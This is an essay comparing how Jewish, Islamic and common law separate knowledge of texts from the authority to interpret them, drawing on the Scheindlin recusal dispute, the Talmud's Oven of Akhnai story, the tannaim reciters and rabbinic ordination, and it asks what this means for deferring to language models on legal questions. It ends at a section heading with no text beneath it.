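# Knowing a text and having the authority to interpret it in Jewish, Islamic and common law, and what this implies for deferring to AI

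## What it means to know a text and what it means to have the say over it

Jewish law, Islamic law and the common law of England and its former colonies all rest on large bodies of text. In all three, the person who knows the texts best may not be the one with the authority to interpret them. A law professor may have spent a career studying a statute that a judge first reads on the morning of a hearing, but the judge's reading still decides the case.

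An American dispute from 2001 is an unusually clear example. Shira Scheindlin, a federal judge in New York, was hearing more than 860 lawsuits that investors had brought against more than 200 companies and about 40 banks over the sale of new shares. She had bought and sold some shares of this kind herself. Many of the banks asked her to step down and filed sworn statements from two professors of legal ethics, Geoffrey Hazard and Charles Wolfram. Both had applied the federal statute on when judges must withdraw and concluded that she had to. Scheindlin (2001), in *In Re Initial Public Offering Securities Litig*, refused to admit either statement.

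Scheindlin reasoned that expert witnesses are there to help with facts, and since nobody disputed the facts, only the meaning of the statute was left to decide. The professors could advise the banks, sign their brief or argue for them in court, and earlier they could have filed a brief of their own. All of these are ways of making an argument, which has to persuade the judge. Expert testimony is meant to carry weight partly because of who gives it, and Scheindlin would not give anyone that kind of weight on the meaning of an American statute.

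The earlier decisions that she collected give two different reasons for the rule. One appeal court had said that a judge already has expert knowledge of the law, so outside help adds nothing. Another had said that each dispute has one applicable legal rule and needs "only one spokesman of the law". The first reason is a claim about the judge's knowledge, and it can be false. It is hard to believe that Scheindlin knew more about judicial ethics than Hazard and Wolfram did, and she did not claim to. The second reason holds even when the judge knows less. She added the practical worry that no court could hear every expert, and listed 24 law professors who wrote about ethics, some of whom already had a view on her case. American courts do make an exception and may hear experts on foreign law, where the judge is unfamiliar with the texts and has no part in settling what they mean for anyone else.

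The banks then asked a higher court to remove her. Writing for that court, Pooler (2002), in *In Re Certain Underwriter, Defendants, in Re Initial Public Offering Securities Litigation*, disagreed with parts of Scheindlin's reading. One part concerned an exception that lets judges sell a small shareholding and stay on a case if they discover it after putting substantial time into the case. Pooler wrote that Scheindlin had failed to appreciate how the exception applied to her. The test was how much work had been done, not how long the case had been open, and the court file already had more than 2,000 entries. Scheindlin therefore kept the case, partly on grounds she had not seen. Her authority to rule came from her office, within the limits set by the higher court, and did not depend on her being right about the statute.

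The same rule keeps experts from telling juries what the law means. Welty, in *Legal Expert Witnesses*, describes the trial of John Edwards, a former presidential candidate, over almost a million dollars that friends had spent hiding his pregnant mistress. The defence wanted Scott Thomas, a former federal election commissioner, to testify that such payments were not campaign contributions. The judge excluded him, apparently because she thought the jury could understand election law without him and because his testimony would have amounted to a closing speech. Thomas still knew election law after he left the commission, but he could no longer vote on the commission's decisions about it. Welty allows for exceptions. For instance, a court deciding whether a lawyer did a competent job may need another lawyer to describe what competent lawyers do.

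### The terms

Textual mastery is knowing what a body of texts says, including being able to recall, locate and compare passages. A football supporter who can recite the offside rule and all its amendments has mastered that text. Interpretive authority is the standing to settle what a text requires, so that others must or may act on that reading. The referee has this authority, so a disallowed goal stays disallowed even when the supporter is right. The strength of interpretive authority varies. The loser of a lawsuit must comply with the judgment, while a person who asks a religious scholar a question often receives something closer to permission to rely on the answer, and she may be free to ask someone else.

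Philosophers also distinguish authority over what we should believe from authority over what we should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives a doctor's diagnosis as an example of the first, because it is a reason for the patient to believe that she has the illness. A source has this kind of authority, called epistemic authority, when its judgement on some question is a better guide to the truth than one's own. Epistemic authority is always relative to a subject and to a person. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, points out that a virologist has no special standing on plumbing, and that a grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without knowing much zoology. The difference in reliability also has to be large enough to matter. We would not normally treat someone who is right 80 per cent of the time as an authority for someone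 who is right 78 per cent of the time.

A person or body has practical authority if its directives give others a reason to act, whether or not they agree. The encyclopedia's example is a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A driver who is sure that 65 would be safe still has a duty to keep to 55.

To defer is to adopt someone else's judgement, in belief or in action, because it is theirs. A patient defers if she takes the tablets because the doctor said so, but merely agrees with the doctor if she reads the trials and reaches the same conclusion. Some philosophers go further and hold that an authority's judgement replaces one's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them, a view called pre-emption.

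These things often occur in the same person, so they are easy to confuse. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who was given the power to command because she knows more than others about fires and rescues. But a recruit who knows more about a particular warehouse does not take over command of a fire there. Someone can also master the texts without having epistemic authority. They may be able to quote every decision on careless driving and still be a poor judge of whether a particular driver on a wet road was careless.

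### Three bodies of law

Halakha, the religious law of Judaism, starts from the Torah, the first five books of the Hebrew Bible, in which tradition counts 613 commandments. Judaism also has an oral law, most of which Rabbi Judah ha-Nasi edited into the Mishnah around 220 CE. Rabbis in Babylonia and the Land of Israel debated the Mishnah for almost three centuries afterwards, and the Talmud combines the Mishnah with the record of those debates. There are two Talmuds, and according to My Jewish Learning, the Babylonian one became the ultimate source of halakha. A Jew with a question about practice asks a rabbi. Hard questions may go to a posek, a rabbi whose rulings others follow, and the written answers form a literature called the responsa. Rabbinical courts decide disputes, and in Israel they have state jurisdiction over parts of family law. In antiquity a high court, the Sanhedrin, could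 make law for all Jews, but nothing has replaced it. According to *Jewish Law*, a research guide from the University of Miami Law Library, a legal work gained its authority from the Jewish people's acceptance of it over time, without government backing, and an older source often outranks a newer one.

Islamic law is based on the Quran, which Muslims hold to be the word of God revealed to Muhammad, and the hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. Case Western Reserve University's *Islamic Law* distinguishes sharia, God's unchanging law, from fiqh, human scholars' interpretation of it. A Muslim can take a question to a mufti, a qualified jurist, who answers with a fatwa. According to the Bodleian Libraries at Oxford, a fatwa is neither binding nor enforceable, and its authority comes from the mufti's education and status. Disputes go to a qadi, a judge, whose judgment binds the parties.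 The US Federal Judicial Center notes that the scholars usually work independently of the state and that the force of their opinions varies from country to country. No single body speaks for all Muslims. There are four main Sunni schools of law and a predominant Shia one. In Sunni theory, the nearest thing to a final word is ijma, the consensus of qualified jurists, which the Federal Judicial Center describes as conclusive.

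The common law developed in the English royal courts, and versions of it now operate in the United States, Australia, most of Canada and many other countries. It has no founding scripture. Its texts are statutes, which legislatures pass, and case law, which is the law contained in judges' past decisions. A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts must or should follow. People take questions to a lawyer, whose advice binds no one, and disputes to a judge. The common law has the clearest chain of command of the three traditions, because lower courts in each jurisdiction follow higher ones, up to a final court of appeal.

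### How far each tradition separates the two

Many judges in the classical Islamic world gave legal scholars' opinions the weight that Scheindlin refused to give Hazard and Wolfram's. In a hard case, a qadi commonly wrote to a more learned mufti, sometimes in another country, to ask what the law was. Courts routinely upheld the fatwas that the parties brought, and a judge who set one aside usually did so because he found another fatwa more convincing. In Muslim Spain a judgment was invalid unless a legal specialist had approved it first. The qadi, whom the ruler had appointed, still held the power to bind the parties, but he often took his reading of the law from a private scholar. Among Twelver Shia, the largest branch of Shia Islam, the predominant school goes further and tells every believer who cannot derive the law personally to follow a jurist who can.

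Halakha is harder to classify. People follow a posek largely because they respect his learning, so his knowledge gives him much of the authority that a common law judge gets from appointment. Yet rabbis also hold that learning alone may not settle a question. Two scholars can draw opposite conclusions from the same sources, and according to *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol I*, on Sefaria, both conclusions are then correct as theory and both are Torah. People still have to know what to do, so halakha has rules for choosing between the two views. The rejected view is still not an error, so on this account more knowledge could not have settled the choice.

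### What changes with language models

A language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can produce and analyse language. This includes more legal and religious text than any person could read, and the model learns from it without the things that used to accompany such learning.

In the past, a would-be mufti normally studied for years under recognised scholars, until a teacher judged him ready and gave him a certificate. The manuals for muftis required a sound mind and good character as well as legal training. According to the manuals, an ordinary person could hardly test a mufti's scholarship and should go by his apparent piety. People who followed a mufti's ruling relied on his memory, training and character together, along with his reputation among neighbours who would remember a bad answer, and they had no need to say which of these justified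 their trust. A language model supplies only the memory. Books did that too, to some extent, but a book does not take in the details of one family's quarrel over an inheritance and return an answer that reads like a ruling.

Scholars disagree about whether this makes a model an epistemic authority. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites the philosopher Hauswald, who argued in 2025 that AI can be one in a functional sense, because people relate to it much as they do to human experts: it knows more than they do, they cannot see how it reached its answer, and they defer to it. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), by contrast, denies that chatbots have expertise,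 judgement or responsibility. The denial of expertise looks the weakest of the three. On a well-known definition by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which Jäger quotes, an expert has many true beliefs about a field, more than most people have, and fewer false ones. A model might well meet this definition, if it has beliefs at all. Responsibility is different, because having true beliefs, however many, does not make one answerable for a ruling.

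In the 1990s a group of American linguists offered judges their expertise for interpreting statutes, and Poirier (1995), in *On Whose Authority?*, asked who had authorised them and on whose terms. The same question now arises about software. Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeal judge, has used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained" (*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, 2026). *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found at best a moderate correlation between models' answers to questions of legal interpretation and people's answers, which is limited support for the appealing idea that a model trained on so much ordinary writing can show how people ordinarily use a word.

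That result concerns accuracy, and better models could overturn it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* raises a worry that would remain even then. Parties go to court over a word because it has more than one plausible reading. A model that states a single meaning as fact leaves out the other readings and the reasons a judge would have had to give for rejecting them. Even if the model were perfectly accurate, the losing side might still get no explanation from anyone accountable for the decision.

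The question is when knowing the texts better gives other people a reason to defer to a reading, and what rabbis, muftis and judges have required besides knowledge. Some of these requirements may be rough ways of checking whether a scholar knew the law, in which case a sufficiently reliable machine could do without them. Others may have had nothing to do with knowledge.

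## The Talmud's dispute over an oven and the refusal of miraculous proof

In one story in the Babylonian Talmud, a rabbi has the right answer to a legal question, a voice from heaven confirms it, and his colleagues rule against him anyway. The story is on page 59b of Bava Metzia, a volume mostly about civil law. Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai* gives the full text.

### The oven and the proofs

The dispute was about a clay oven that someone had cut widthwise into rings, with sand put between them. Under the biblical purity laws, a vessel that touches certain things becomes ritually impure and passes the impurity on to food, but a broken vessel does not. Rabbi Eliezer ben Hyrcanus, who lived in the first and second centuries CE, held that the oven was no longer a complete vessel and so could not become impure. The other rabbis held that it could, because it still worked as an oven. Luban (2004),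 in *The Coiled Serpent of Argument*, traces the difficulty to a rule in the Mishnah that an oven becomes liable to impurity once its manufacture is complete, which means once someone has fired it hot enough to bake a sponge cake. The rule leaves open what happens when someone cuts the oven up and reassembles it with unbaked filling. Courts often face similar questions, such as whether a houseboat is a house.

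According to the Talmud, Eliezer gave every argument in the world, none of which it records, and the other rabbis were not persuaded. He then said that if the law was as he held, a carob tree would prove it, and the tree jumped a hundred cubits, or about 50 metres (some say four hundred cubits). The rabbis replied that nobody brings proof from a carob tree. He called on a stream, which began to flow backwards, and they gave the same reply. He called on the walls of the study hall, which began to fall. Rabbi Joshua told the walls that they had no business interfering in a legal argument between scholars. In the story, they stopped falling out of respect for Joshua, but did not straighten up, out of respect for Eliezer, and are still leaning.

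Finally Eliezer appealed to heaven. A voice asked why the rabbis were disputing with him, when the law agreed with him on every matter. Joshua replied by quoting Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." A later rabbi, Jeremiah, explained that the rabbis pay no attention to heavenly voices because God had already given the Torah at Mount Sinai and had written in it "After a majority to incline." Rabbi Nathan later met the prophet Elijah and asked him what God had done at that moment. Elijah answered that God had smiled and said, "My children have triumphed over Me."

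### The two verses in context

Neither verse is obviously about rabbis and heavenly voices. In Deuteronomy 30, Moses tells the Israelites that the commandment is not too hard for them or too far away. Nobody has to go up to heaven or across the sea to fetch it, because it is already in their mouths and hearts. Joshua's use of the line is a stretch, but Luban reconstructs the argument behind it. If the law is within ordinary people's reach, a reading that cannot persuade even the rabbis without a voice from the sky is not the law Moses described.

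Jeremiah's use of Exodus 23:2 is harder to defend. In one translation on Sefaria, the verse begins "Do not follow the crowd in doing wrong" and then forbids witnesses to pervert justice by siding with the crowd. Jeremiah quoted only the last three Hebrew words, which mean roughly "to incline after the many". An alternative translation on Sefaria suits him better, because the verse ends with a separate instruction to follow the majority. The translation in Sefaria's *Baba Metzia 59b* has "the mighty" instead of "the many", and on that reading the verse isn't about majorities.

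On the most natural reading, the verse counts against the rabbis. It opens by forbidding people to follow a majority into wrong, and a voice had just told the rabbis that their majority was wrong. Luban admits that Jeremiah seems to have won by cheating, then offers two defences. The first is that the rabbis believed nothing in the Torah was accidental, so they thought a phrase could carry a meaning of its own outside its sentence. They said that Rabbi Akiva, Eliezer's student, could derive rulings from a single letter. The second is that a warning against following the majority into wrong is only useful to people who have some other way of telling what is wrong. The Israelites in the desert had Moses, but later generations had only the debates of their scholars, so the majority was the best guide left. I find the second defence much more attractive, but it does not quite fit the dispute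 over the oven, because the voice had just given the rabbis another way of telling.

The citation therefore cannot be the source of the rabbis' authority to overrule the voice, because the verse supports them only if a reader has already granted them authority over its meaning. The Talmud scholar Daniel Boyarin, whom Sefaria quotes, more or less accepts this. In his view Joshua was "instituting and creating the Oral Torah" as well as making a claim about interpretation. Secular courts have done something similar. Luban notes that judges themselves decided *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case that established the power of American judges to review legislation.

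### The ban and what came of it

*Argumentation and its limits* complains that many people who admire the story end it at God's smile, although the Talmud's account continues. That same day the rabbis collected and burned everything that Eliezer had declared pure, then agreed to ostracise him. Akiva offered to break the news, fearing that someone less suitable would do it and destroy the world. He dressed in black, sat at the distance required from a banned man, and told Eliezer that his colleagues seemed to be keeping away from him. Eliezer tore his clothes, took off his shoes, sat on the ground and wept. A third of the world's olives, wheat and barley were ruined, and whatever he looked at burned.

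Rabban Gamliel, who headed the rabbis' court and was responsible for the ban, was on a boat when a huge wave rose over him. He guessed that the ban was the reason. He stood up and told God that he had acted for God's honour, not his own or his family's, "so that disputes will not proliferate in Israel". The sea then calmed.

Eliezer's wife, Imma Shalom, was Gamliel's sister. From then on she kept her husband from saying a daily prayer of supplication, because she was afraid of what would happen if he poured out his grief to God. One day she mistook the date and thought that nobody would be saying the prayer (in another version, she went to the door to give bread to a beggar). She came back to find him praying and told him that he had killed her brother. Then a horn sounded from Gamliel's house to announce his death. She explained that she had a tradition from her grandfather's house that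 all the gates of heaven may be locked except those for victims of verbal mistreatment.

That last line is why the story is in Bava Metzia. Bresinsky's *The Oven of Akhnai = BT Bava Metzia 59a-b* includes the passage leading up to it, which is about a law against wronging people with words. The law forbids asking a shopkeeper the price of something one doesn't intend to buy, or reminding a penitent of his past. The rabbis compare shaming someone in public to shedding his blood, and the oven story serves as an example.

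This makes it difficult to read the story as a simple celebration of human reason. Blau, in *Authority, Heavenly Voices and the Interpretation of Torah*, points out that readers who find individual freedom in the story have missed that a majority is forcing its decision on a dissenter. Still, Gamliel's death does not vindicate Eliezer about the oven, and the ruling stands. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59* quotes the scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, who holds that God accepts majority rule but not as an excuse for causing pain. God accepts Gamliel's reason at sea, yet Gamliel still dies once his victim complains. Luban sees a case of what the philosopher Michael Walzer called dirty hands, where a ruler does what the public good requires and is still guilty of a wrong.

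The Jerusalem Talmud's version, which Sefaria's *Achnai’s Oven and “It is not in the heavens!”* prints beside the Babylonian one, puts the ban first. Eliezer calls on the carob tree only after Akiva tells him about it. The Jerusalem Talmud explains that Eliezer knew the law follows the majority and was offended only because his food had been burned in front of him. In this version he did not object to majority rule, and the miracles look more like a protest than evidence in an open case.

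### Why the signs did not count

The rabbis answered that the tree and the stream were not legal reasons. A jumping tree has no bearing on whether a stack of clay rings is an oven. This answer is convincing for the tree, the stream and the walls, but the voice addressed the legal question directly. The rabbis did not tell Eliezer that nobody brings proof from a voice, and Joshua needed a verse to reject it. Luban replies that even the voice gave no argument and only vouched for Eliezer, which puts it in roughly the same position as the two ethics professors whose sworn statements Scheindlin refused to admit. The professors had not written the statute, however, so a closer comparison, also Luban's, is James Madison walking into the Supreme Court to explain what the framers of the Constitution intended, and the justices telling him to go away.

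Perhaps the rabbis had reason to distrust signs. Luban sees a hint of this in the disagreement over how far the tree jumped, since reports of miracles depend on fallible witnesses. The medieval commentator Rabbenu Hananel went further and, according to Sefaria's *Baba Metzia 59b*, thought the whole episode was a dream. The Tosafists, a school of commentators in medieval France and Germany, suggested that the voice spoke only to defend Eliezer's honour, not to give God's judgement on the oven. Blau wonders whether they simply could not imagine the rabbis knowingly ruling against the truth. But nobody in the story doubts the voice, and if God had not been on Eliezer's side, it is hard to see in what sense God's children defeated him.

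Gamliel's reason for the ban was to preserve unity. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, explained that it was meant to deter others from endlessly disputing majority decisions. As Luban puts it, a court can settle disputes only if people accept its wrong rulings along with its right ones. A baseball umpire will eject a player who argues with a call even when the umpire knows the player is right. Abraham, in *The Oven of Akhnai*, adds that the majority view is usually a sign of the truth as well as a means of keeping order, though in this case the voice had left only order as a justification.

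Unity is a good reason for having a final decision, but it does not determine who should make it. The voice had said that the law agreed with Eliezer everywhere, so a promise by the rabbis to follow him in everything would have ended disputes at least as well as voting did. Gamliel also offered unity as his reason for the ban, not for ignoring the voice.

That leaves Joshua and Jeremiah's reason, that God had handed the law over to human judges. Rabbenu Nissim, a fourteenth-century Spanish rabbi, developed this argument most fully. According to Blau, he accepted that Eliezer was right and that the majority knew it after the voice spoke. He thought they still had to keep to their ruling, because the system requires scholars to reach decisions by their own effort and intelligence. Prophets cannot receive messages on demand, and prophecy would one day stop, whereas there would always be scholars.

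Blau notes that the unreliable supply of prophecy shows why the law needs scholars, but not why they should ignore a message that does arrive. For that he turns to Isaac Abravanel, a fifteenth-century commentator, who argued that if later prophets could settle what the Torah means, people would start asking them for new directions too, and might eventually let them cancel the Torah. The ban on heavenly help therefore protects the original revelation from later ones. This seems to me the best of the explanations, since it covers true messages as well as false ones.

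The drawback is that the rabbis required people to treat as impure an oven that heaven had declared pure. An essay from Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious college, argues that if the aim of study were to discover the truth, the rabbis should have retracted as soon as they learned of their mistake, whatever the rules of procedure. It concludes that study has some other aim. A rabbinic commentary on Psalms, quoted by Luban, supports that view. In it, God gives Moses forty-nine reasons for ruling each thing pure and forty-nine for ruling it impure. Moses asks for a clear answer, and God tells him to follow the majority. If that is how the law works, a vote does not override the truth, because there was no single answer before the vote. But in the oven story, heaven does have a single answer, the same one Eliezer gave.

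Luban also considers a less flattering explanation, that the rabbis who wrote the Talmud benefited from a story in which rabbis outrank God. The rabbis in the story burned food they had good reason to think was pure, and it is hard to see what this achieved apart from asserting their authority over Eliezer's. The suspicion is fair, but people writing only to glorify their own power would probably have left out the ruined crops and the death of the man who ordered the ban.

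### Forgotten laws and false prophets

The Talmud also describes leaders refusing to seek heaven's help when there was no vote to protect, which suggests that the rabbis did not refuse the voice only to protect their vote. In Temurah 16a (on Sefaria), the Israelites forgot three thousand laws while mourning Moses. They told the biblical Joshua, Moses' successor, to ask heaven for the laws, and he answered, "It is not in heaven." Generations later they asked the prophet Samuel to do the same. He quoted a verse beginning "These are the commandments", and took it to mean that no prophet could introduce anything new from then on.

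In a second tradition on the same page, Joshua forgets three hundred laws and develops seven hundred doubts, and the people want to kill him. God tells Joshua that giving him the answers is impossible and advises him to keep the people busy with a war. Also on this page, people forget 1,700 inferences, verbal analogies and fine points during the days of mourning, and Othniel restores them by sharp reasoning.

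This is a stricter rule than the one about the oven. The Israelites were asking only for laws that God had already given to Moses and that they had since forgotten, and God would have been a perfect witness to what those laws were. No majority stood to lose its authority, and no dissenter threatened the peace. Yet the laws could be restored only by reasoning, not by revelation. Abravanel's argument applies well here, because observers cannot tell a prophet who restores an old law from one who invents a new one.

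Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and codifier, turned the principle into criminal law. In a passage on Sefaria, he cites "It is not in heaven" to show that no prophet may make any innovation. In *The Laws Of The Basic Principles Of The Torah*, he rules that anyone who claims God has told him how a law of the Torah should go is a false prophet, to be executed by strangulation even if he produces a sign. But if a prophet tells people to break a commandment as a temporary measure, they must obey. A prophet may thus have practical authority in an emergency without any authority to interpret the law.

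Maimonides also treats signs differently from Rabbenu Nissim. For Rabbenu Nissim, the message about the oven was true, but the rabbis could not use it. For Maimonides, a prophet who brings such a message must be lying, because God has already said that he will not settle the law in this way. A judge who followed Maimonides would reject the message as false, so he would never have to rule against what he knew to be true. This position is more comfortable, but it does not easily fit the oven story, in which the voice really did come from heaven.

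### A heavenly voice that the rabbis followed

In another Talmudic passage, a heavenly voice does settle a dispute. According to Eruvin 13b, as Posen Library's *Hillel and Shammai* translates it, the followers of two early teachers, Hillel and Shammai, argued for three years over whose rulings were the law. A heavenly voice then announced, "Both these and those are words of the living God," but added that the law follows the House of Hillel. Jewish law still generally does.

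The rabbis of the Talmud saw the conflict with Joshua's position. An earlier teaching had let people follow either school, and the rabbis asked how that could be so after the voice had ruled. One of their answers, as Ohr Somayach's *Eiruvin 7* explains, is that the teaching follows Joshua, who held that no heavenly voice can influence a legal decision. On this account, only some rabbis accepted the principle of "not in heaven".

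Medieval commentators tried to reconcile the two stories. The Tosafists suggested that the voice in the oven case was only defending Eliezer's honour, in which case heavenly voices may ordinarily count and the stories do not conflict. Rabbenu Nissim could not use this answer because he took the voice at its word. The Tosafists' other answer depends on a remark elsewhere in the Talmud that Hillel's school had more members and Shammai's had sharper minds. The voice that backed Eliezer opposed a majority, whereas the one that backed Hillel agreed with the majority and was needed only because the rabbis were unsure whether a larger group should outvote a cleverer one. Abraham, in *Pluralism and Tolerance, Lesson 2*, describes the schools' dispute as a question of whether to count heads or feet. On this reading, a heavenly voice may help when the judges cannot agree on how to count, but it may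 not overrule them once they have a majority.

The Talmud then explains why Hillel's school deserved to win if both sides were speaking God's words. According to Sefaria's *Elu v'Elu*, its members were kindly and humble, studied Shammai's rulings as well as their own, and even put Shammai's first. The rabbis did not claim that Hillel's school knew more, though people who study their opponents' views before their own may well become better judges.

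## Memorisers, ordained judges and the limits of obedience in rabbinic law

The rabbis of Babylonia relied on people who knew the Mishnah by heart. They called such a person a tanna, or repeater. The same word also refers to the early rabbis whose opinions the Mishnah records. When scholars were unsure of the wording of an old tradition, they asked a tanna to recite it. My Jewish Learning's *Sotah 22* calls the reciters "living books". A tanna recited in front of a sage, who confirmed or corrected the text, so the tanna did not have the final say even on wording.

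The rabbis needed the reciters but were rude about them. Page 22a of Sotah, a volume of the Talmud, discusses a man who has read the Bible and learned the Mishnah but has not "served" scholars. One rabbi calls him an ignoramus and another a boor. A third compares him to a Samaritan, who keeps the written Torah without the rabbis' traditions, and a fourth to a magus, or Zoroastrian priest. Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak preferred the last comparison and quoted a popular saying, "The magus chants and does not know what he is saying". The saying goes on to make the same complaint about the tanna, or reciter. The comparison had some basis, since the scholar Shai Secunda, cited by My Jewish Learning, found that Zoroastrian rules for priests treated study mostly as memorising sacred texts by repetition.

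An older teaching on the same page goes further and holds that the tannaim destroy the world. The rabbis found this hard to believe, because they thought people who learn the laws help to keep the world going. Ravina, a Babylonian rabbi, explained that the teaching referred only to tannaim who issue rulings based on what they recite.

Commentators disagree about what such a person lacks. Rashi thought that "serving" scholars meant studying the reasoning behind the Mishnah, in which case a tanna could gain what he lacked through more study. Others took the word literally, to mean attending a scholar in person and learning from his conduct, which studying texts could not replace.

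The rabbis also blamed qualified scholars who did not rule. A verse in Proverbs describes a woman who has "cast down many wounded" and killed many. The rabbis applied the first half to the student who rules before he is ready, and the second to the scholar who is ready and does not rule. Maimonides explained that the scholar's silence leaves the work to people who will get it wrong. The Talmud sets the threshold for ruling at forty years (of age or of study, depending on the commentator) but waives it for a scholar who equals the best in his town, so the standard depends partly on who else is available.

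### From study to practice

Even a student who understood the reasons could not issue a ruling based on his studies alone. According to an early teaching in Sefaria's *Bava Batra.130b*, nobody may derive the law from a statement made in study, or from watching a rabbi decide a case, unless the rabbis explicitly say it is the law for practice. Rabbi Asi asked his teacher, Rabbi Yohanan, whether the students should act when he told them "this is the law". Yohanan told them not to, unless he added that he meant it for practice.

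The medieval commentator Rashbam explained that observed cases are unreliable because a student watching his teacher cannot know all the facts the teacher relied on. The reason for distrusting study is less obvious, and the word may be a textual error. Meiri, a thirteenth-century commentator quoted in My Jewish Learning's *Bava Batra 130*, noted that earlier authorities had a version with *talmid* (a student) in place of *talmud* (a statement or study). On that reading, the teaching only warns against taking the law from a student who may not have thought the matter through.

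The teaching adds that someone who has received a practical ruling must not extend it to other cases by comparison. The rabbis objected that they compared cases all the time, and Rav Ashi limited the warning to injuries that make an animal unfit to eat because it will die within a year. A cut on one side of an organ may kill the animal, while a cut on the other side may not. Injuries described similarly in the texts can therefore differ in an important way that someone who knew only the texts would not see.

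Rava, another Babylonian rabbi, applied the same caution to his own rulings. He told two students that if they found a flaw in one, they should bring it to him before tearing it up, because he might have an answer. If they found the flaw after his death, they should not tear the ruling up, because he might have had an answer, but they should not follow it either, because a judge "has only what his eyes see" and must rule on his own understanding. A common law judge bound by a higher court's precedent must follow it even if he thinks it is flawed.

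The Shulchan Arukh, a sixteenth-century code, later defined what counts as a ruling when it limited what students could decide while their teachers were alive. Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate* reproduces the passage. A student may say which of two authorities the law follows, as long as no actual case is in front of him. He may also repeat law that is obvious to everyone. One opinion lets him quote an earlier authority's decision on exactly the same question, but not compare one case with another himself. He could therefore show as much knowledge of the texts as he liked, provided he left applying them to new cases to his teacher.

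### Sinai and the uprooter of mountains

After so much contempt for reciters, it is surprising that a Babylonian academy choosing a head was advised to prefer the man who knew the sources (Horayot 14a). Rav Yosef was nicknamed "Sinai", and his rival Rabba was called an "uprooter of mountains". A commentary on Sefaria explains that Yosef knew the early texts in order, as if he had just received them at Mount Sinai, while Rabba knew them in less order but reasoned more sharply. The Babylonians wrote to the Land of Israel to ask which kind of scholar should come first, and were told Sinai, because "everyone requires the owner of the wheat".

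Yosef turned the job down. According to a parallel account in Sefaria's *Uprooting Mountains*, he did so because astrologers had told him he would lead for only two years. Rabba led for twenty-two years before Yosef took over. During Rabba's tenure, Yosef would not even summon a bloodletter to his house, and went out to find one like anybody else.

The Jewish Press' *Depth Or Breadth?* (2018) gives the usual explanation of the wheat, that nobody can reach a proper decision without all the relevant sources, however clever he is. This is persuasive, especially where the texts are memorised, because a brilliant argument fails if an early source contradicts it, and somebody has to remember that source. But this shows only that an academy needs an owner of wheat, not that he must be its head. Under Rabba the academy presumably had both his sharpness and Yosef's knowledge of the sources, since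 Yosef was still there to ask.

Another rabbinic text uses wheat to make nearly the opposite point. A king gives two servants wheat and flax. One bakes bread and weaves a cloth to cover it, while the other, to his shame, returns the wheat in a basket. According to this text, God gave the Torah as wheat for people to make into flour.

The Talmud also has a story about a knowledgeable but uncritical colleague. Yohanan quarrelled with his study partner Resh Lakish, a former bandit, who then fell ill and died. The rabbis sent Elazar ben Pedat to console Yohanan, and Elazar produced an early source to support whatever Yohanan said. Yohanan was not consoled. He told Elazar that Resh Lakish used to raise twenty-four objections to everything he said, and that giving twenty-four answers made the law clearer. "Do I not know that what I say is good?" he asked. Elazar's citations were presumably accurate,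 but they could not show Yohanan where he was wrong.

The preference for Sinai was a preference between two men who could both reason about the law. Yosef was less sharp than Rabba, but nobody treated him as a mere reciter. The rabbis considered wide knowledge necessary for authority but not sufficient, and sometimes the best reason to prefer one qualified scholar to another. Even this preference was not settled, and the passage opens by recording that earlier rabbis had disagreed about it. Later, according to Sefaria, four scholars agreed to be led by whoever could say something the others could not refute, and Abaye became their leader. The passage ends by leaving undecided whether to prefer Rabbi Zeira, who was sharp and raised difficulties, or a slower colleague who reached conclusions.

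### Ordination

To become a judge with full powers, a scholar needed semikhah, ordination by someone who already had it, in a chain that tradition traced back to Moses. Hadran, a Talmud-study organisation, gives the main rules in *Sanhedrin 14*. Ordination required three people and could happen only in the Land of Israel with the candidate present, so rabbis there could not ordain someone in Babylonia by letter or messenger. Once ordained, a judge could also sit abroad. Only ordained judges could, for example, impose fines, which are penalties the Torah sets regardless of the size of the loss, such as the double payment owed by a thief.

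These requirements had little to do with how much a candidate knew. The Talmud mentions two scholars of equal standing, one of whom was ordained because he was present, while the other was elsewhere and was not. Yohanan tried repeatedly to ordain Hanina and Hoshaya, who were learned and righteous, but something always prevented it. They told him not to be upset, because they were descended from the priest Eli, whose family could never be ordained. Akiva ordained Rabbi Meir, but people did not accept it because Meir was so young, and he had to be ordained again later.

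The second ordination took place after Rome had banned ordination on pain of death for both parties and threatened to destroy any city where it happened. To protect the cities, Judah ben Bava went to a deserted spot between two mountains and between the cities of Usha and Shefaram. There he ordained Meir and four others, or five in another version. When soldiers found them, he told the new judges to run. He was too old to run himself, and the soldiers drove three hundred iron spears into him. The Talmud says that the law of fines would have been lost if he had not acted. Every tanna would still have remembered the texts on fines, but nobody would have had the power to apply them.

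Authorisation also determined who paid for mistakes. In Sanhedrin 5a, the scholar Mar Zutra decided a case wrongly, and Rav Yosef told him that he owed nothing if the parties had accepted him as their judge, but otherwise had to pay. The rabbi known as Rav advised anyone who wanted to judge without this risk to get permission from the exilarch, the head of the Jewish community in Babylonia. This permission was separate from ordination. A version of the rule in the Shulchan Arukh, reproduced in Sefaria's *NLP And Psak*, covers an expert who follows one side of an old dispute without knowing that general practice has gone the other way. If he has the exilarch's permission or the parties' consent, his verdict is reversed where possible, and where it can't be, he does not have to pay. Permission moved the cost of a judge's honest mistakes to the losing party, who in the case of consent had agreed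 to take the chance, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

The chain of ordination broke, probably in the fourth or fifth century, and an attempt to renew it in 1538 failed. Rabbis still receive an ordination called semikhah, but Moses Isserles, who wrote glosses on the Shulchan Arukh, explained that it serves only to let the public know that a student is ready to rule and has his teacher's permission. A student whose teacher has died does not need it. This later ordination depends more on knowledge than the ancient one did, and it confers less authority.

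### The rebellious elder and Rabbi Joshua's Day of Atonement

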